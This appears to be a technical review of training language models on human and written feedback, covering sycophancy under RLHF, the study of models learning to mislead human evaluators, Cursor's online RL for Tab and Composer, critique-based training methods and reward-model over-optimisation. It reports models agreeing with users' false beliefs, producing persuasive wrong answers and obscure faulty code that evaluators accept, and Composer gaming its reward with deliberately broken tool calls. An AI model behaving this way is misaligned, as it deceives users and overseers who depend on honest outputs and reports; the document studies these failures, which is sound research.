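Suppose a user asks which planet is largest and says they think it is Saturn. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise explains that it is Jupiter. Raters who compare the two kinds of reply choose the agreeable one only slightly more often, 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, training raises agreement from 20% to 23%. With a much weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, agreement rises to 65%.

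The starting model's confidence also matters, and the danger is greatest where its answers already vary. If it had agreed with the user only 1% of the time, the same training at $\beta = 0.1$ would have raised this to just 7%.

A developer who compares average rewards could miss that training can make agreeable replies more common even when they score lower on average than corrections. Suppose a model's replies are agreeable 20% of the time and corrections otherwise. Every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeable replies score −0.5 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeable replies then average −0.15, and training with a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 10$) makes them very slightly rarer. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 1$), however, the charming replies gain so much probability that agreement rises to 39%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction of the change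 can reverse in this way as training pushes harder for reward.

The difference in reward comes from raters' choices between replies that endorse the false belief and replies that correct it. When training changes the model only slightly, its effect depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement, rather than on how many pairs favour agreement. A few strong objections to sycophantic replies can therefore outweigh a lot of mild approval. For example, if raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, the average reward favours correction.

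Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that people were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Or raters may share the user's false belief, so the wrong answer looks right to them. In that case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. It would apply directly to thumbs data, because a user who thinks Saturn is the largest planet also decides whether to click thumbs-down on the correction.

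Researchers have tested whether reward models favour replies that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 replies that accepted the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that accepted the error had the higher average score.

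On most prompts, the reward models scored correction above agreement. The researchers next drew several replies to each prompt from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more replies made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised predecessor. The formulas assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so they predict the direction of the change better than its size.

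Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent training from increasing sycophancy. In the Saturn example, a penalty of 0.2 points would keep the model's rate of agreement at its original 20%. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect when a reply endorses a false belief. If the detector makes systematic errors, the model may learn to exploit them.

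### Wrong answers that people accept

A sycophantic reply repeats an error the user already believes. Training on approval might also teach a model to convince people of new errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they could check the answers.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. One was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), and the other was trained specifically for this task on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, a different model wrote short programs. In a pilot study, people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding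 any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, which averaged 34.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the question-answering task, 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

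After training, people approved more outputs, although the outputs were rarely more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong outputs 18 to 24 percentage points more often after training.

| Training | Approval (change in points) | Wrong outputs accepted | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
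| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness alone doesn't explain their errors. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one case, a program from before training failed the evaluator's tests although it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, while one from after training passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing.

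As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the same algorithm but rewarded actual correctness. The outputs became more accurate, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible for the larger rise.

The source of the flaw in the question-answering reward is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The generator could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to check its answers, so they could reward little besides persuasive argument.

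They repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, the level of random guessing. They conclude that the missing text entirely explains why the original model's reward rose without any gain in accuracy.

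Their follow-up experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. When they restored the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made a difference. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

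Wen and colleagues responded in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and said they themselves had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This is reasonable to study, but it is narrower than standard RLHF, which the original paper's title suggests. The set-up does resemble the common situation in which a user asks a chatbot about a long document they haven't read, then clicks thumbs-up on a plausible answer.

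The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense programs. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but did not rerun the experiment. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and think this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

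### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers have more at stake when they accept a code suggestion than users do when they click a thumb to rate an answer, because the code becomes part of their work. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company has plenty of these decisions to train on.

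In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model gets the most reward by showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance and no others. The threshold reflects how many useless interruptions the company thinks a useful suggestion is worth. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

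The training method needs suggestions from the current model, since old data records how people responded to an earlier version. Cursor therefore releases each new version to its users and trains on their responses, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

If the 28% is a relative increase in the acceptance rate, as seems likely, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. If the model had only withheld 21% of its suggestions, all of which programmers would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen by about 27%. The figures are therefore what we would expect if the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. Fewer bad suggestions make the product less annoying, but the figures aren't evidence that the model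 got better at writing code.

A programmer who accepts a suggestion thought it worth taking at that moment, but the code may be wrong, and the programmer may later delete it. Programmers may also accept a rough suggestion because fixing it is quicker than writing the code from scratch, or reject a correct one because they had a different design in mind. Someone pressing Tab usually decides much faster than the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who had ten minutes and a way to run the code but still accepted many faulty programs.

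Cursor later used signals that take longer to arrive. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks on request. The signals are whether its edits stay in the codebase and whether users send dissatisfied follow-up messages. In the company's trial of an updated version, the measure of lasting edits rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. These changes are small, and the company gives no margins of error. Whether an edit lasts is a better sign of useful code than a keypress, but an edit with a bug can also last if nobody notices the bug.

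Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

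Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. Their argument is more convincing for code, which has to run, than for conversation, since the real users in GPT-4o's trial liked the version that OpenAI had to withdraw.

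## Text trained on written critiques

When a user clicks thumbs-down or a programmer rejects a suggestion, the developers learn that something was wrong but not what. A written critique explains the problem, but ordinary reward-based training can't use its words. One solution is to have the model revise its output using the critique, then train it on the revision.

### Imitating the revision

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) trained summarisers using a method called Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). A model summarises a Reddit post, and a person writes a critique of the summary. With the critique in its prompt, the model writes five revisions, then selects the one that best incorporates the critique. The researchers then fine-tune a model to produce the selected revision from the post alone, without the draft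 or the critique, so it has to learn to write the better summary on its first attempt.

Experienced annotators wrote critiques of 5,000 summaries, each addressing the summary's most important shortcoming. They also compared two other summaries of each post and wrote an ideal one. The data and the human evaluations cost $40,000. The models that wrote and revised the summaries had 175 billion parameters, because smaller models could rarely act on a critique. When the researchers told GPT-3 to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest version produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion parameters.

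After training on the revisions, the model wrote summaries that beat the annotators' own 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained to imitate the annotators' summaries and 27.3% for one trained on the unrevised drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the lead over imitating the annotators is only weak evidence that revisions make better training examples. Combining the critiques with the annotators' comparisons produced a larger improvement. The researchers drew 64 summaries from the ILF model and kept the one that scored highest on a reward model trained on those comparisons. In a separate evaluation, the summaries chosen this way beat the annotators' 50.8% of the time.

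Scheurer and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were responsible for the better revisions. Even when the model revised its summary without a critique, people preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time, so a second attempt helped a good deal by itself. With a critique, they preferred the revision 63.9% of the time, and choosing the best of five revisions raised this to 69.1%. The critiques had a clearer effect on the faults they described. Revisions fixed the main fault 49.6% of the time with the critique and 30.8% without it.

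The selection step may have been the weakest part of the method. People preferred the model's chosen revision to a random one 56% of the time, but preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. Length was also a strong predictor of people's preferences in the earlier summarising experiments.

### Learning to do without the critic

ILF trains a model only on revisions that look good. Song and colleagues combine critiques with reinforcement learning, so the model also learns from failed revisions. Like Scheurer and colleagues, they assume that critiques are available during training but not afterwards, since most users want a good answer to their first request.

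Their learner is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and the critic is Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion. For puzzles and mathematics, the critic receives the problem and the learner's answer, then writes a critique of up to 200 words that ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The learner tries again with its first answer and the critique in the prompt. The reward is determined separately, by a program that checks the final answers to puzzles and mathematics problems and by a language model that scores stories. A mistaken critique can therefore lead to a bad revision, but it can't make a wrong answer to a puzzle count as right.

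In self-distillation, a model given a critique acts as the teacher for the same model without the critique. Suppose the model writes a lighthouse story in which a letter is burned, then receives a critique and writes a version in which the keeper pockets the letter. Training makes the second version a more likely response to the original request. The revision prompt tells the model to write a fresh answer without mentioning the critique. Otherwise, the model might learn to begin first drafts by thanking someone for feedback it never received.

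The idea of training a model to behave as if it had been given some text, even when it hasn't, goes back at least to 2021, when Askell and colleagues used it to build the effect of a long prompt into a model's weights. With written critiques, the extra text differs for each answer because it responds to that answer's mistakes.

Suppose the learner gives $N$ first answers to a prompt $x$ and revises each of them, and call the revisions $z_1, \dots, z_N$. Self-distillation then changes the weights in the direction

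$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i\, \nabla \log \pi(z_i \mid x), \qquad a_i = r(z_i) - b.$$

The gradient $\nabla \log \pi(z_i \mid x)$ is the direction that makes revision $z_i$ more likely as a first answer. It is multiplied by $a_i$, the revision's reward, $r(z_i)$, minus the average reward of the first answers, $b$. The update therefore makes a revision more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below. Song and colleagues add this update to ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers.

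### Choosing the average

Subtracting the average reward of the revisions themselves, as in GRPO, is a poor choice when critiques are good. If 95% of revisions succeed, all eight revisions in a group succeed $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of the time, and the group then provides no signal. The better the critic, the more often this happens, even if the learner's first answers are still mostly wrong.

Comparing revisions with first answers avoids the problem. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct and all eight revisions are. Each revision has an advantage of zero relative to the other revisions, but 0.75 relative to the first answers. The signal disappears only when the first answers are as good as the revisions. In experiments on logic puzzles and mathematics, this baseline gave better first answers than the GRPO-style one.

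Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, solve a similar problem in product recommendation. They train a recommender using a language model that imitates a particular customer based on that customer's past ratings and reviews. The simulated customer comments on each recommendation, and the recommender revises it. GRPO then scores the original and revised recommendations as one group, so successful revisions score higher than the originals that failed. The reward depends on which item the real customer went on to choose. The researchers report more accurate recommendations on three sets of Amazon reviews, and the recommender doesn't need the simulated customer after training.

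Song and colleagues knowingly accept a statistical flaw in self-distillation. The revisions come from a model that has seen the critique, so they are not a fair sample of what the model would write without it. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the revision's probabilities without and with the critique. For long answers, small differences at each token multiply into an enormous number. On problems from a mathematics competition, the average logarithm of this ratio was 142, or a factor of more than $10^{61}$. They leave the correction out, which biases the update, but training was more stable and the results were better than with two methods that keep the correction and limit its size. They also tried imitating only the correct revisions, much as ILF does, and this worked less well.

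### Predicting the critique

In feedback modelling, the learner predicts what the critic will write about its answer. The quantity to maximise is

$$J - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward over both answers, $c$ is the critique of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ (0.2 in the experiments) sets the weight of the prediction task. The second term is the usual penalty for predicting text badly. At no point does it tell the learner which answer to give.

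It is less obvious why learning to predict critiques should improve the answers. One reason is that it provides a training signal even when every answer in a group fails and the reward provides none. The model has to predict each word of the critique, including the words that identify the step where the answer went wrong. To do this well, it has to represent good and bad steps in the problem differently, and it uses the same weights to write answers.

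Feedback modelling is more vulnerable to a bad critic than self-distillation is. In self-distillation, a revision based on a wrong critique will usually fail, and the reward will penalize it. Feedback modelling trains the learner to predict the critique, so it rewards the learner for reproducing the critique even when it is wrong.

### First answers after training

Song and colleagues tested both methods on three kinds of puzzle, on mathematics and on writing. In Knights and Knaves, the model works out which of five people always tell the truth and which always lie. In Binary Matrix, it finds the distance from each cell in a grid to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path it finds a route around obstacles. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and LitBench contains requests for stories. The table shows the quality of the model's first answers, before any critique. "Two-turn GRPO" is ordinary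 reinforcement learning on a first answer and a revision, with the critique in the prompt for the revision.

| Task | Starting model | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
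| MATH500 (trained on DAPO problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath problems) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (score from 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains over GRPO are very large on two of the puzzles and much smaller in mathematics. The puzzle tests used new examples generated the same way as the training examples, while MATH500 differs more from the training problems. On AIME24, a harder set of 30 competition problems, no method scored above 9%.

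In Song and colleagues' experiments, two-turn GRPO improved first answers, but usually by about as much as ordinary GRPO, which used no critiques. Their claim that two-turn training yields little gain in the first answer is broader than these results support. Two-turn GRPO had more effect on the second answer, where accuracy on Knights and Knaves reached 63.6%, so the model had mainly become better at using a critique within a conversation. Binary Matrix is a striking exception that Song and colleagues don't explain. It may matter that two-turn training gives a first answer some reward when its revision succeeds, even if the first answer was wrong.

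On Shortest Path, the model trained on reward alone with ordinary GRPO ended up answering "infeasible" to every problem. That answer is correct whenever the grid has no route, which could account for most or all of the model's 38.5% score. On the other grids, the model received a reward of zero, which contained no information about where a route might be, whereas a critique could identify a legal move that the model had missed.

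On MATH500, training gave the model much of the benefit of a critique. One critique raised the untrained model's accuracy from 37.6% to 58.3% on its second attempt. After feedback modelling on the DAPO problems, the model scored 56.7% on its first attempt. On Knights and Knaves, training raised accuracy far above the 11.9% that the untrained model reached after a critique, because improvements accumulated as better first answers led to better revisions.

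The LitBench result is harder to interpret because no person read the stories. Song and colleagues compared their methods with Feedback Descent, which rewrites the prompt in response to feedback and leaves the weights unchanged. In their version, five rounds of rewriting with 20 training examples reached a score of 8.25, close to the 8.40 from feedback modelling. Better instructions alone therefore produced much of the improvement, which suggests that the model could already write stories that the judge would score highly. On WritingBench, a broader test scored by GPT-4.1-mini, self-distillation raised the score from 5.71 to 6.71, while Feedback Descent lowered it to 5.30. The gain from self-distillation was smaller than on LitBench, which may mean that some of what the model learned was specific to stories or to the judge that scored them. The training also used no KL penalty, which leaves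 more room for over-optimisation against a judge.

### What the critic gives away

Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each critique with a single sentence that told the learner whether its answer was correct. With these replacements, self-distillation produced worse first and second answers on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves than full critiques did, so the learner had gained something from the rest of the critique.

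Part of the benefit of the written critiques may have come from answers they gave away. Song and colleagues print three example critiques, and two include the solution. In one, the critic lists every cell on a correct route through the grid, and the learner's revision follows it exactly. In the other, the learner has added two numbers wrongly and the critic supplies the right total. A critique like this is close to a demonstration by a model about 30 times the learner's size. Removing the words takes away both the explanation and the answer, so the comparison can't show which one helped. Training another learner directly on the critic's own solutions would help separate the two effects, but the experiments don't include this.

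The third example is a Knights and Knaves problem. The critic correctly objects that the learner has trusted one character's statement without proof, and suggests trying a truth table. In the revised answer, the learner mentions a truth table but doesn't construct one, then says who is lying "through process of elimination". It identifies all five roles correctly. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, self-distillation reinforces this unsupported reasoning along with the correct result.

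After training by feedback modelling, a learner can write its own critiques and revise its answers without the larger model. When Song and colleagues let it do this for up to five rounds, its answers on Knights and Knaves and MATH500 improved, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds. Feedback modelling increased the gains from self-critique but not the number of rounds over which the learner kept improving. In mathematics, rewarding useful self-critiques with reinforcement learning made little difference unless the learner also practised predicting the larger model's critiques.

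### Why words can be faster than rewards

Theoretical work, including a 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues that Song and colleagues cite, has examined how much a learner can gain from feedback in language. A simple example shows why learning from such feedback can take exponentially fewer attempts than learning from acceptance or rejection alone. Suppose a reader will accept a lighthouse story only if the writer makes the right decision on 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the keeper opens the letter and whether the ship survives. If the reader only accepts or rejects each draft, the writer may need to try all $2^{20}$ combinations, or just over a million drafts. If the reader instead names one wrong decision each time, the writer needs at most 21 drafts. With $n$ decisions, the maximum falls from $2^n$ drafts to $n + 1$.

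The exponential advantage of critiques over rewards depends on generous conditions. The critic must always be right and must point out a new error each time, and the writer must understand the critique and fix the error without undoing earlier corrections. The reward must also be all-or-nothing, with no credit for a nearly correct draft. If the reader marked each draft out of 20, the writer could change one decision at a time, check the mark, and also finish within 21 drafts.

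Song and colleagues analyze a similar difficulty. If the starting model succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers to estimate reliably even one component of the change that would increase the reward. On Binary Matrix, where the starting model succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, 99% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Even the correct answers may reveal only a few of the ways the model's internal representation needs to change. Song and colleagues prove that learning to predict critiques can move the representation in the directions that the reward barely affects.

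The proof covers early training, when the model still gives its original answers, and it uses a much simpler mathematical model than a real language model. It also assumes that the critiques vary enough to provide information about all the neglected directions. Under these conditions, the model has something to learn from, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will improve.

### Rewards for phrases

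*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts written critiques into numerical rewards for particular phrases. GPT-4o first critiques each output and lists the good and poor phrases that the critique refers to. A smaller model learns to produce the same kind of critique and list, then marks up each new output while the generator is training. Every token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, every token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. PPO then uses these rewards to compute a separate advantage for each token.

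In the lighthouse story, "burned the letter" would get −1 and a well-written description of the storm would get +1. Unlike in GRPO, the mistake about the letter would not lower the storm description's score.

On the Reddit posts that Scheurer and colleagues collected, Text2Grad scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.262 for ordinary PPO and 0.259 for ILF. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, which tracks quality poorly. The results for code are more convincing because programs either pass their tests or don't. Averaged over four benchmarks, the starting model solved 61.1% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 62.5% after PPO and 66.1% after Text2Grad.

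Song and colleagues object that this reduces language to the same kind of numerical signal that reinforcement learning already uses. They are right that the generator receives only a number. A reward of −1 makes "burned the letter" less likely, but it gives no information about what to write instead, such as putting the letter in a pocket. This wouldn't matter in the example with 20 decisions, where marking a yes as wrong leaves only no, but most phrases in a story have thousands of alternatives.

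Omissions are a particular problem because a missing sentence has no tokens to mark. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's worry that publishers may reject the manuscript, but the phrases it labels as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Training on these labels would make the model less likely to mention either, without making it more likely to mention the worry.

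The written critiques matter even though they are converted into numerical rewards. When GPT-4o labelled phrases without first reasoning about the output and writing a critique, the trained model's average score on the code benchmarks fell to 59.2%, below that of the starting model. Explaining the fault seems to have helped GPT-4o find it. The smaller model that provides the rewards during training is far from accurate, especially outside code. On general questions, GPT-4o had marked only 46% of the tokens that the smaller model marked as poor, and the smaller model missed 78% of those that GPT-4o had marked. On code, the figures were 84% and 29%.

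None of these studies compares Text2Grad with self-distillation or feedback modelling on the same tasks, so the objection is untested. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's feedback with human feedback on the Reddit summaries. ROUGE-L was 0.286 with human feedback and 0.291 with GPT-4o's, a negligible difference on a rough measure. Song and colleagues used only a model as critic. They expect feedback from real users to be noisier and more subjective, and think it would probably need filtering first.

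## An expert who repeatedly corrects the reward model

Scheurer et al. and Song et al. used written critiques to train the generator itself. Critiques can also train the reward model, which then scores many thousands of outputs that the critic never reads. This saves expert time but brings back the problem of over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) pause training when the expert's score falls, collect critiques of the generator's current outputs, use them to correct the reward model, and then resume training.

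### The shape of over-optimisation

The idea builds on the curves that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, with a large reward model in place of human judges. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained generator and the starting one. Under reinforcement learning, the large model's score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the generator gains as it moves away from its starting point, and $\beta$, which here is not the weight of the KL penalty, reflects how quickly the gains erode. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 28. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 moves the peak to about 81. In the experiments, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, while $\beta$ fell as the model grew, so generators could be optimised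 further against larger reward models before the score began to fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, because random error in the proxy can't explain a fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus well-behaved independent noise, training would partly select outputs whose scores the noise had raised. The true score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. By contrast, a reward model that has learned to score longer stories higher may be accurate up to 300 words and still reward length at 3,000.

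If unfamiliar outputs cause the fall, new feedback on those outputs should help. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate by how much. Divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stretches and train a new reward model at the start of each. One stretch gains $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, so all $k$ together gain

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The new feedback adds $\beta d \log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

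*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated updating over four rounds, again with a large reward model as the judge. Each round collected preferences on responses that the latest version of a small generator wrote for 1,000 instructions. Agreement between the proxy reward model and the judge improved, mostly in the first three rounds, but some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the proxy on comparisons from all rounds worked better than training it on only the newest ones.

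Restarting the generator from its original weights each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest version instead, a generator that had over-optimised did not recover, even with an updated reward model. Stopping training before over-optimisation is therefore an important part of Ye and Benton's method.

### Short stories and experiment plans

Ye and Benton address tasks that a few experts can judge well but slowly, and that no program can check. They simulate this with three language models. A strong model plays the expert, a weaker one is the generator, and a copy of the weaker one is the proxy reward model. The expert and the proxy each write about an output before scoring it from 0 to 100, and GRPO trains the generator on the scores.

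In one task, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, writes short stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 acts as the expert. Its prompt contains a request for a detailed critique and a description of its taste, which includes a dislike of clichés and "explicit philosophical musings". When Opus grades the same story several times, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

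In the other task, the generator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. It reads a proposal for research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The roughly 360 proposals come from two training programmes for researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 is the expert, and is told that a score of 50 should mean a plan that a median alignment researcher might write.

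Ye and Benton first trained the generators directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. Stories improved by 39 points and plans by 18. They treat these gains as the most that training could achieve and report other methods as a share of them, called the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score after the method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score after training on the expert} - \text{starting score}}.$$

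The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by Burns and colleagues, who studied strong models trained on weaker models' labels. Their version, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses, measures the gap from the weak supervisor's performance.

The upper end of the gap depends partly on judgement. When Ye and Benton kept training the generators on the expert's scores, the output collapsed into repetition, so they chose a cut-off by hand based on how far the collapse had gone. A method that recovers 100% of the gap has matched direct training on those scores at that cut-off, and a better method could in principle exceed it.

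They then trained each generator against a copy of itself, which used the expert's grading instructions but received no corrections. This closed 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Even these gains required some help from the expert, who scored the generator every 50 to 100 training steps so that the researchers could stop training once its score fell.

### Correcting the proxy's prompt

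The least resource-intensive way to correct a proxy that is itself a language model is to give it better instructions. In Ye and Benton's main version, the expert model reads ten outputs, along with its own and the proxy's critiques of them, then writes a scoring rubric for the proxy. For stories, the expert writes 20 rubrics. The researchers keep the three whose scores best match the expert's on 800 stories and average the scores those three produce.

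Training then runs for 50 steps, after which the expert scores 100 new stories. If the average score has fallen by more than one standard deviation, the researchers collect critiques of the latest stories and write new rubrics. Otherwise, training continues. Most of the expert's work is therefore choosing rubrics and watching for over-optimisation, as each rubric is written from only ten critiques.

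For stories, rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert judgements, a fiftieth of the number direct training needed. Almost all the gain came before the second update. Ye and Benton think a proxy's judgement becomes harder to change through its prompt once a generator has been optimised against it. Most stories also scored nearly full marks under the later rubrics, which left GRPO little difference in score to learn from.

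For plans, rubrics recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer judgements, but the plain prompted proxy had already recovered 39%. The difference is too small to interpret with one or two runs per method, but the results show no sign that the rubrics helped. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may need less guidance on how to grade. Another possibility is that Haiku and Opus, which come from the same company, started with similar standards.

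Other ways of using the prompt did no better. Putting five examples of the expert's grading in the proxy's prompt led to faster over-optimisation than rubrics did. Using separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap but required around 5,000 judgements, and the same approach did not help with plans. It also made no difference whether the researchers asked for critiques of random outputs or of outputs where the proxy's grades were inconsistent or differed most from the expert's.

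### Correcting the proxy's weights

Fine-tuning was much more effective. The expert grades a batch of outputs, and the proxy learns to reproduce the expert's full critique, deliberation and score. Every few hundred training steps, the expert grades outputs from the latest generator, and the proxy trains on those too. The method needs a large first batch, because a small amount of fine-tuning made the story proxy agree with the expert less than before.

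The table compares the methods. "Fewer" means fewer expert judgements than direct training on the expert's scores.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Better task instructions, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Uncorrected proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with updated rubrics | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, smaller batches | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
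| Fine-tuned proxy, largest batches | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

For stories, the version with the fewest judgements used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 per update, while the version that closed the gap used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 per update. Ye and Benton think the versions with fewer judgements fell short mainly because training was unstable in the later rounds, and that different settings might fix this.

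In the first row of the table, an automatic method rewrote the generator's instructions using the expert's feedback, and Qwen's stories did not improve. This is some evidence that the training did more than convey to the generator what the expert wanted. In Song and colleagues' experiments, however, rewriting the prompt produced most of the improvement in stories. The two studies used different generators, judges and methods of rewriting, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

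Ye and Benton also tested whether the later feedback had made the proxy better or had only kept it up to date with the generator. They used the story proxy from each round to train a new generator from scratch, without updating the proxy further. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which had seen only the original generator's stories, did not. The later proxies had evidently learned from critiques of optimised stories about faults that are rare in ordinary ones.

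### Scores without explanations

In another version, the proxy was a conventional reward model that Ye and Benton fitted to the expert's scores alone, without the written feedback. They used as many graded stories as in the largest fine-tuned version. Each update brought the proxy's scores back into line with the expert's, but within 200 steps the generator was over-optimising again.

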